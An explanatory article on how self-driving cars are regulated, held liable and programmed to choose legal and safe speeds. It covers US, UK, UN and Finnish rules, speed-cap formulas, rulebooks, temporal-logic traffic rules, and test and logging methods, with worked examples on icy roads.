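California police used to find it difficult to cite a robotaxi because traffic tickets were written for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them and let it go without a ticket. Since July 2026, a state law called AB 1777 has allowed officers to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the DMV.

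The notice carries no fine of its own, but the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November. For a company with thousands of cars, that is a much stronger deterrent than a fine of a few hundred dollars. It also affects the whole fleet, as a programmed speed does.

### The petition about Tesla's robotaxis

Federal regulators don't enforce speed limits, but they can treat software that breaks them as a safety defect. On 23 September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA about Tesla robotaxis that allegedly sped through active school zones. The agency opened case DP26010 on 9 October to consider the petition. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* explains that this is not yet a formal investigation. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether there are grounds for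 one.

The evidence so far is limited to three videos from social media. NHTSA counts four incidents, with no reported crashes or injuries, and estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles. Four incidents are too few to establish how often the cars speed. Tesla's logs could be used to measure this, and a formal investigation would let NHTSA demand them.

Software that breaks traffic laws has led to recalls before. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose software was programmed to roll slowly through some stop signs, as many drivers do. A year later it recalled about 363,000 more, partly because its system could exceed speed limits or respond too little when the limit changed. NHTSA regarded the software's behaviour as a safety risk in both cases, even though a human was supervising. The case for a recall is stronger with a robotaxi, because no supervisor can correct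 its speed.

### Britain and the UN rules for driverless cars

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out the clearest rules on who is responsible. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in a position to take over is the "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted if the car speeds while driving itself. Cars with no such person also need a licensed operator. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

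To be authorised, a car must be able to drive safely and legally. The Act ties safety to a statement of principles, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is more demanding than matching the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. It also suits the bridge example, since a careful driver who knew of a risk of ice would slow down.

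Under the Act, a car drives legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This leaves room for occasional errors, such as misreading a sign or briefly exceeding the limit downhill. It doesn't seem to cover a car programmed to drive at 112 km/h in a 100 km/h zone whenever traffic does, because that car would break the limit by design.

The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, had considered a more permissive approach. In a 2018 consultation paper, they asked whether automated cars should ever exceed the limit, mount the pavement or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. *My Car Broke the Law*, a *Michigan Technology Law Review* post by a student editor, describes the paper's suggestion of a tolerance like the one police apply to human drivers, 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. That would allow 35 mph in a 30 zone and 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway.

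A published tolerance would be easy to test and the same for every manufacturer. But police leave a margin partly because speedometers and speed guns are imperfect and prosecutions take time, and a car that measures its own speed precisely needs a much smaller margin. The Act that eventually followed contains no speeding tolerance.

UN rules are stricter for automated driving than for driver assistance. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and to adapt its speed to environmental conditions. The system must therefore slow down for ice as well as stay within the speed limit.

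According to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026), UN negotiators approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, moving away from detailed hardware requirements. The UN's vehicle forum had planned to vote on it in June. New UN regulations take effect at least about six months after adoption, so this one could not have been in force by early December. Traficom thinks self-driving vehicles could be on Finnish roads as early as 2028.

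### When a programmed speed contributes to a crash

A speeding ticket is minor compared with a claim for damages. In many American states, a person is automatically negligent if they break a safety law and doing so causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The *Michigan Technology Law Review* post applies this rule to a self-driving car that exceeds the limit by 1 mph to merge into the only safe gap. It concludes that the manufacturer would probably be negligent, even though braking might have been more dangerous.

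Some states are more flexible, including California, which presumes negligence but lets defendants rebut this by showing that they acted as a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law" might have. The merging car could plausibly meet that test, since its designers wanted it to obey the limit and allowed a brief exception for safety. A car programmed to match speeding traffic for a whole journey would have trouble meeting it, because its designers chose not to comply.

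The injured person must also show that the speed made a difference. Suppose an obstacle appears 63 m ahead on a dry road with a limit of 100 km/h, and the car has a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.8. At 100 km/h, the car stops just in time. With a 10% offset, it is doing 110 km/h and hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h. An expert could calculate this from the car's log, and the result would be very damaging evidence. If another driver runs into the same car while it waits at a red light, its earlier speeding is irrelevant.

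A claimant could also argue that the software's design is defective by comparing it with a safer alternative. For a speed offset, the alternative is setting it to zero, which is simple and nearly free. The manufacturer would have to argue that the offset prevented other crashes, and the evidence for that is weak when the differences in speed are small.

A new EU directive on product liability will give European claimants some help with such cases. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. Courts must presume a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, so whether the offset breaches paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 could matter in court as well as in the committee. An EU-wide approval would make that presumption harder to invoke, but would not by itself prove that the design was safe.

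When a driver is using driver assistance, a court can divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The driver, who accepted that he was at fault, had been using Autopilot, an older Tesla system, and was pressing the accelerator when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can still face a claim even when the driver remains responsible and would get the ticket.

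In Britain, a victim will usually not have to establish who was at fault before being compensated. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for damage that an insured car causes while lawfully driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

### When a car keeps to the limit on ice

Suppose a robotaxi crosses the icy bridge at the posted limit of 100 km/h and hits a stationary car. Obeying the limit isn't enough to clear its operator of liability. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as a minimum, so a defendant can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken more care. The car may also have broken the law, because the basic speed rule applies even to cars within the posted limit.

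The dispute would then be about what the operator should have known. If the car had 200 m of clear view and the grip was 0.1, it would have hit the obstacle at about 73 km/h, but it could have stopped in time from just under 70 km/h. The operator might reply that nobody can see black ice and that human drivers were crossing at 112 km/h. That defence is reasonable for a person surprised by ice on a mild day, but poor if the car's thermometer read 1 °C, its map showed a bridge, and a warning sign stood beside the road.

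A fleet operator may also know more than any single driver. If another of its cars slipped on the same bridge ten minutes earlier and reported it, the operator had a warning that human drivers approaching the bridge did not. A claimant may also use the operator's own documents against it. If the company had excluded freezing roads from the system's operating conditions, the claimant would ask why the car was on one.

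A robotaxi's operator is less likely to have to pay for slowing unnecessarily than for failing to slow. If the car slows to 38 km/h for a bridge that turns out to be dry and another vehicle hits it from behind, courts usually start by blaming the driver behind, who should have left enough room to stop. The operator could still share the blame if the car braked suddenly or showed no hazard lights. Operators therefore have a legal reason, as well as a physical one, to slow the car early and gradually.

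## How to write the speed rule for a self-driving car

A law can require a reasonable speed and leave a court to decide afterwards whether the driver chose one. Software needs a number several times a second. A planner that obeys the lowest of several caps can supply one:

v_target = min(v_legal, v_sight, v_grip, v_lead)

- v_legal is the highest speed the designers allow on a road with the limit the car has detected.
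- v_sight is the highest speed from which the car could stop within its sight distance on a dry road.
- v_grip repeats that calculation with the lowest grip that is plausible at the time. It also keeps the car below the speed at which it would slide off a bend.
- v_lead keeps a safe distance to the vehicle in front, for example the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires.

On a slippery road, v_grip is always lower than v_sight, so the car doesn't need v_sight there. Keeping both lets an inspector tell from the log whether fog or ice slowed the car.

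When the car takes the minimum of its four speed caps, a lower cap can still hold it back if another is too high, but nothing corrects a cap that is too low. Suppose each cap is wrongly low 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least one will then be wrongly low about 4% of the time, and in those cases the car will often drive too slowly.

The car also has to meet each cap before it reaches the place where the cap applies. If it brakes gently at a rate a, its highest permitted speed at a distance s before that place is:

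v(s) = √(v_cap² + 2as)

If the cap on the bridge is 70 km/h and the car brakes at 2 m/s², it may still be going 100 km/h when it is 100 m from the bridge. A car going 112 km/h has to start braking about 150 m away.

### Four ways to set the legal cap

The disagreement between keeping to the limit and keeping pace with traffic is only about v_legal. If L is the limit the car has detected and T is the median speed of the traffic around it, designers could choose among four rules:

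- **Strict limit:** v_legal = L.
- **Fixed margin:** v_legal = 1.1 × L, if the margin is 10%.
- **Traffic matching:** v_legal is L or T, whichever is higher.
- **Narrow exception:** v_legal = L, unless going faster is the only way to avoid a collision within the next few seconds.

The table gives the resulting speeds in three cases. In each case, the car can see 200 m of clear road in its own lane, and the traffic is in the next lane. On the icy road, the lowest plausible grip is 0.1.

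| Rule | Dry road, limit 100, traffic at 112 | Probable ice, limit 100, traffic at 95 | True limit 80 misread as 50, traffic at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 100 km/h. Legal, but 12 km/h slower than traffic | 70 km/h (100 without a grip cap) | 50 km/h. Much too slow |
| Fixed margin of 10% | 110 km/h. Close to traffic, but over the limit | 70 km/h (110 without a grip cap) | 55 km/h. Still much too slow |
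| Traffic matching | 112 km/h. Same as traffic, but over the limit | 70 km/h (100 without a grip cap) | 80 km/h. Correct |
| Narrow exception | 100 km/h. Legal, but 12 km/h slower than traffic | 70 km/h (100 without a grip cap) | 50 km/h. Much too slow |

On ice, the choice of legal rule makes no difference if the car has a grip cap. Without the cap, all four rules are dangerous. If something blocked the road 200 m ahead, a car using the fixed margin would hit it at about 86 km/h, and even a car that slowed to the traffic's 95 km/h would hit it at about 65 km/h.

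The grip cap works only if the car identifies possible ice, and its value depends on how much grip the designers consider plausible. At a grip of 0.2, the cap would be about 97 km/h, barely below the posted limit.

The strongest argument for matching surrounding traffic is that it can help when the car misreads the speed limit. But a car following this rule would also drive at 80 km/h on a road where the limit really is 50 and everyone else is speeding.

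The size of the gap helps to distinguish the two. Suppose the software misreads 2% of limits. Suppose also that traffic runs about 30 km/h above the detected limit on half of the misread roads, but on only one in 200 of the others. The chance that the software has misread the limit is then about 67%. If traffic is only 10 km/h above the detected limit, which might happen on 5% of misread roads and 30% of the others, the chance is about 0.3%. (These percentages are invented.)

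A safer design uses traffic only to help estimate the speed limit, L. If the map lists 50 and 80 as the possible limits, the car could conclude from the traffic that 80 is more likely, and it would then drive at 80 even if traffic was doing 92. In a town, the car should require a probability much higher than 67% before choosing the higher limit.

The narrow exception rarely applies, because braking usually gets a car out of the way faster than accelerating. In three seconds, accelerating at 2 m/s² puts a car 9 m ahead of where it would have been at a constant speed, while braking at 6 m/s² puts it 27 m behind that point. Accelerating helps mainly when something threatens the rear of the car and another vehicle is too close behind for it to brake. The exception should relax only the legal cap, because tyres don't have more grip in an emergency.

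### Ranking the rules

Engineers can get the narrow exception by ranking the rules instead of writing a special case. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

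One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. When all the rules form a single ranking, the software compares outcomes on the highest-ranked rule first and moves down only to break ties.

Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h, the posted limit, with another vehicle close behind it, and a truck drifts towards the car's rear. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, the speed limit second and travel time third. The speed-limit score is the seconds spent above the limit multiplied by the highest excess in km/h.

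| Option | Collision | Speed-limit score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 100 km/h | Yes, with the truck | 0 |
| Brake hard | Yes, with the vehicle behind | 0 |
| Go above the limit for 2 seconds, reaching 106 km/h | No | 12 |
| Go above the limit for 60 seconds, reaching 112 km/h | No | 720 |

The car accelerates to 106 km/h and then slows down again. Staying at 112 km/h would save time, but travel time ranks below the speed limit, so no saving is large enough to justify it.

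Censi and colleagues suggest this score because a yes-or-no rule penalizes a car that has to speed by the same amount however much it speeds. But their formula is flawed for auditing because it multiplies the car's highest excess speed by its total time over the limit. A car that spends a minute at 1 km/h over the limit scores 60. If it then spends one more second at 10 km/h over, its score jumps to 610. Adding up the excess second by second would give 70.

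Strict ranking causes trouble if the top rule covers every collision risk, however small. If matching traffic cut the chance of being hit from behind by one in a billion, that would outrank the speed limit, and the car would speed all the time. Driving at a crawl might reduce the risk further, and would then take priority over reaching the destination. The top rule therefore has to ignore risks below a threshold that someone must choose, or count only collisions that are about to happen.

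The order of the rules can also involve a debatable choice that is easy to miss. In one example from Censi and colleagues, avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that another driver causes. A designer could place the speed limit between the two. A collision from behind would be the other driver's fault, so the car would then stay within the limit even if briefly exceeding it would prevent the collision.

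Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses a preference that the existing rules have settled. A manufacturer could therefore add "stay close to the speed of traffic" as the lowest rule, and the car would match traffic only when choosing among options that satisfy the higher rules equally well. The manufacturer could also use the same upper rules in every country and add local rules below them.

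### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A rulebook helps a car choose between imperfect options, but an inspector usually wants to know whether the car broke a rule. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at different times, is well suited to checking this. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used it to write rules for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They started with legislation, the Vienna Convention and court decisions, restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check, and then translated it into a formula.

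Their rule for maximum speed is, in simplified notation:

G(v ≤ v_lane ∧ v ≤ v_view ∧ v ≤ v_type ∧ v ≤ v_brake)

G means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and". The four values are the limit for the lane, the highest speed from which the car can stop within its field of view, the limit for its type of vehicle, and the highest speed from which it can slow comfortably for a lower limit ahead. A car that stays below all four also stays below the lowest, so this formula is equivalent to the cap formula.

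The narrow exception could be written in the same language:

G(v > v_limit ⇒ O[0,3] danger)

The arrow means "implies", and O[0,3] means "at some point in the last three seconds". If a danger ends 12 seconds into a recording, the car may stay above the limit until 15 seconds, but it has broken the rule if it is still speeding at 16 seconds. A computer can check this if the designers have defined "danger" using measurements such as the time left before a collision.

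Maierhofer and colleagues' rule against impeding traffic is useful because it compares the car's speed with the lowest of the car's own speed caps, not the speed of the vehicles around it. A car doing 100 km/h in a 100 zone therefore can't break the rule, even if everyone else is doing 112. The rule also doesn't apply when a slow vehicle is ahead.

Under their threshold, a car impedes traffic only if it is at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below its lowest speed cap. This is generous, since a car doing 50 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit would comply.

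The rules have two gaps on ice. Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules with settings that assume a 200 m field of view and very strong brakes, which puts v_view at 180 km/h. If the software kept those settings on ice, a car slowing from 100 to 38 km/h would be 62 km/h below its lowest cap and would count as impeding traffic. Another rule treats braking harder than 2 m/s² as unnecessary when no vehicle is ahead, so a car that detected ice late and braked firmly before the bridge would break that rule. Designers can close both gaps by calculating v_view from the current grip and adding suspected ice to the valid reasons for braking.

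Maierhofer and colleagues checked the rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 78% kept to the maximum-speed rule, 63% kept a safe distance and 99.8% complied with the rule on impeding traffic, but only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Each recording lasts only a few seconds, so fewer drivers would have complied over a whole journey. A self-driving car that obeyed every rule would drive much more strictly than most of the people around it.

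### What counts as a reasonable speed

Formal rules are hardest to write where the law is vague. Lawyers call a term such as "reasonable" open-textured because no definition settles every case in advance. Dutch traffic law, for example, has many fairly precise rules. Drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, and when two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies, as in the cap formula. But the law also has a general ban on endangering or impeding traffic, which can override the more precise rules.

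Programmers can write known exceptions into the software. In the Netherlands, for example, a police officer's instructions take priority over signs, and temporary signs take priority over permanent ones. But programmers can't list every situation in which an otherwise legal speed becomes dangerous, and a car that uses only the listed rules can't detect a missing exception.

Other design approaches have the same problem. To prove before a car is sold that it always drives at a reasonable speed, engineers need a number to prove it against. Training a network on examples requires someone to label each speed as reasonable or not. Past court decisions are of limited help because they depend heavily on the facts of each case and are too few and inconsistent for a network to learn a reliable boundary.

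A self-driving car needs a policy that keeps it within the law under any plausible interpretation, which doesn't require a complete definition of a legal speed. Suppose some judges would accept up to 70 km/h on a bridge that may be icy and others only up to 50. A car that crosses at 50 satisfies all of them. This policy fails if another judge would call anything below 60 an obstruction, because no speed then satisfies everyone. The designers then have to decide whether it is worse to drive too fast or to obstruct traffic, or a regulator has to publish a required speed.

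Dutch liability law is a reason to choose the lower speed on ice. The owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist normally has to pay compensation unless the crash was due to force majeure, and courts generally don't accept unusual weather as force majeure.

### Teaching the rules to a learned planner

Besides capping a network's speed, engineers can check or constrain its whole plan with handwritten rules, as systems such as SafetyNet and InterFuser do. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) replaces the learned planner with complete textbook planners. Two other recent projects instead used rules during training, so the network would learn to follow them.

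In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to copy an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. They then turned parts of Britain's Highway Code into rules a computer could check. The speed rule takes the lowest of four thresholds, for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. In a second round of training, the network generated several actions for each scene, and the software rewarded those that obeyed the rules and stayed close to the automated driver's action.

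After training only to copy demonstrations, the network followed the safe-speed rule in 43.6% of the scenes labelled icy. After the second round of training, it followed the rule in all of them. Dagda and colleagues attribute the early failures to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules.

But the result is weak evidence about real ice. The simulated drives took place in clear and rainy weather, and a vision model labelled the road surface from the images, so many of the "icy" roads were probably just wet. The software that predicted the car's movement left out tyre slip. The same kind of rule checker supplied the rewards and graded the final test. The experiment shows that a network can learn to slow down when given an ice label, but not that the label is right or the chosen speed is safe.

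The speed rule may not have caused most of the improvement. When Dagda and colleagues left it out of the rewards, speed violations rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The best version of the network braked more often in general, which could also have lowered its speed in the icy scenes. The rewards didn't include completing the journey, so they did little to discourage excessive caution.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 planners on the rules for 34 traffic signs, on simulated roads based on maps of Moscow. A planner passed a run only if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination. On speed signs, standard planners passed 10–35% of runs. One of these, the network PlanT-2, rose from 30% to 96% after training on drives in which the software had forced the planners to obey the signs.

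The standard planners had no explicit information about the rules, so their low scores don't show that they ignored signs they had understood. When Smirnova and colleagues removed the meaning of the signs from the retrained network's input, its score on speed signs fell from 96% to 18%, so it had improved by learning to respond to the signs and not merely by driving more slowly.

The retrained network also has dedicated memory for the sign currently in force, so it can keep applying a zone limit after the sign is out of view. The Tesla in Brussels often failed to do this. However, the benchmark gives planners the correct signs, so it doesn't test whether a car would misread 30 as 50. It also mostly tests one rule at a time, while several apply at once on an icy bridge.

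### Changing the limit instead of the car

A road authority can lower the posted limit when roads are likely to be slippery, which also slows human drivers. In Finland, winter limits begin in October and November and usually lower the limit from 100 km/h to 80, according to *Safe speed*, a guide from Liikenneturva, the country's road safety organisation.

*Seasonally changing speed limits* (Peltola, 2000) reports that a two-year Finnish experiment with winter limits reduced accidents by 14%, although average speeds fell by only 3.8 km/h. That is plausible, because if traffic had averaged 90 km/h beforehand, the power model with an exponent of 3.9 would predict roughly 15% fewer injury crashes. Injury crashes alone fell by 11%, which could have been due to chance, but a later follow-up found a statistically significant fall of about 28%.

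In *Safety effects of lower speed limits during winter months*, Klang (2018), a Finnish traffic safety engineer, estimates the effect of lower winter limits on about 8,900 km of road in 2010–2014. Each winter, the limits prevented about 36 of an expected 249 injury accidents and about 8 of an expected 29 deaths. Klang argues that the limits are necessary because drivers don't adapt enough to the conditions by themselves.

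A seasonal limit is the same on a dry winter afternoon as on an icy morning, but variable signs can respond to the weather. Rämä (1999), in *Effects of weather-controlled variable speed limits and warning signs on driver behavior*, studied a Finnish road where weather stations automatically triggered a reduction from 100 to 80 km/h. Bad conditions alone slowed freely moving cars by 6.3 km/h on average, and the lower limit slowed them by another 3.4 km/h. The lower limit had a larger effect, 5.3 km/h, where the bad conditions were hard to see. The lower limit also made drivers' speeds more uniform.

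This suggests that variable signs help most with hazards like black ice, which drivers tend to miss. But slowing by 5 km/h is far too little to let them stop in time on ice. A self-driving car that obeyed the sign would slow by the full 20 km/h, and its grip cap might still require it to go slower.

The evidence on crashes is less certain. *Muuttuvien nopeusrajoitusjärjestelmien turvallisuus* (Rämä, Schirokoff and Rajamäki, 2003) compared eight Finnish roads before and after they got variable limits.

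| Type of system | Change in winter injury risk | Change in summer injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic classification of road conditions, with slipperiness warnings | −13% | −2% |
| No automatic classification or warning signs | +8% | +21% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and the two groups also used different kinds of sign. Still, a poorly controlled system could plausibly do harm, because drivers may infer from a high variable limit that the road is good. Rämä and colleagues report that raising the limit in normal or poor conditions, against the operators' policy, increased speeds more than raising it in good conditions did. Peltola, in *The role of seasonal speed limits in speed management*, likewise warns that limits can encourage excessive speed when they don't match the conditions, perhaps especially if they are variable.

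Systems for fog have had larger effects. Rämä and colleagues cite a Dutch system that cut average speeds by 8–10 km/h when it lowered the limit from 100 to 80 km/h. They also cite a German one that reduced motorway accidents by about 20%.

Some countries lower the limit in rain without changing any signs. On French motorways, it falls from 130 to 110 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second and a wet-road grip of 0.4, the lower limit shortens the stopping distance from about 184 m to 134 m. On a dry road with a grip of 0.8, a car stops from 130 km/h in about 101 m. To stop in the same distance in the rain, it would have to slow to about 95 km/h. A rain limit doesn't apply to black ice that forms on a clear night.

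A car that relies on stored maps can have the wrong speed limit when limits change. If its map still has the summer limit of 100 km/h after a Finnish road has switched to its winter limit of 80, the car will drive 20 km/h too fast in the season when conditions are worst. Fintraffic's *The traffic situation and road conditions may lower the speed limit* describes hundreds of electronic signs that adjust the limit to weather and traffic, too often for any stored map to stay current.

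### Tests and logs

An ordinary score for driving quality doesn't show that a car obeys speed rules. In *TrafficSignBench*, planners with higher general driving scores did slightly worse overall at obeying signs and reaching their destinations. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), tests that compare a network's plans with recorded drives can reward it for holding its speed, because most recordings show straight driving. A useful test has to make the car change its speed. Smirnova and colleagues designed their scenes with this in mind, because a car that normally drives at 50 km/h will pass a test with a 50 sign even if it can't read the sign.

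Each way of setting the legal cap needs a different test.

| Rule | Track test | What to look for in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | Change the limit with signs, zones and times of day, and load an outdated map | Any speed above the correct limit |
| Fixed margin | Repeat those tests at every margin the driver can select | Margins that the car adds to misread limits |
| Traffic matching | Surround the car with vehicles that speed by increasing amounts | Which vehicles it matched, and whether it has a maximum |
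| Narrow exception | Stage real emergencies and harmless close approaches from behind | The danger, and how soon the car returned to the limit |

Speeding traffic is a good test for all four, because a learned planner may follow the vehicles around it even if nobody programmed it to. On a closed track with a limit of 100 km/h, ten vehicles could surround the car and drive at 112 km/h, then at 130. The inspectors should repeat the test with a 30 km/h limit, and with the other vehicles crossing an icy patch at full speed. If the car passes all of 300 varied runs, the inspectors can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of similar runs.

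An ice test needs icy, wet and dry strips of road that look alike. The inspectors should change the order of the strips between runs so that the software can't learn it. They would measure the car's speed as it reaches each strip and check whether it could stop before a soft obstacle. A car that slows for every strip would pass on ice but fail on the dry strips. The inspectors would also have to measure the grip before each run and refreeze the surface when necessary, because repeated braking breaks up thin ice.

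After the car is on sale, its logs can show how it behaves on ordinary roads. The car should record every cap, not only the lowest, along with its actual speed and the source of the speed limit. Five four-byte numbers stored ten times a second take up less than 1 MB an hour. Whenever the car exceeds the limit, it should also record the danger that justified doing so, including the sensor measurements and not just a network's written explanation.

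Regulators could then look for patterns in how a fleet uses the emergency exception. If cars use it every few kilometres, it has become a general permission to speed. If they use it repeatedly at one junction, the junction may be dangerous or the stored speed limit may be wrong.

Engineers can also use the logs to check whether the car's estimates of ice are accurate. If a fleet estimates a 20% chance of ice on each of 1,000 crossings, about 200 should turn out to be icy. For some crossings, roadside sensors and slip reports from other cars could show whether there was ice. If only 20 were icy, the cars are slowing down far too often, and if 500 were, their grip caps are too high.
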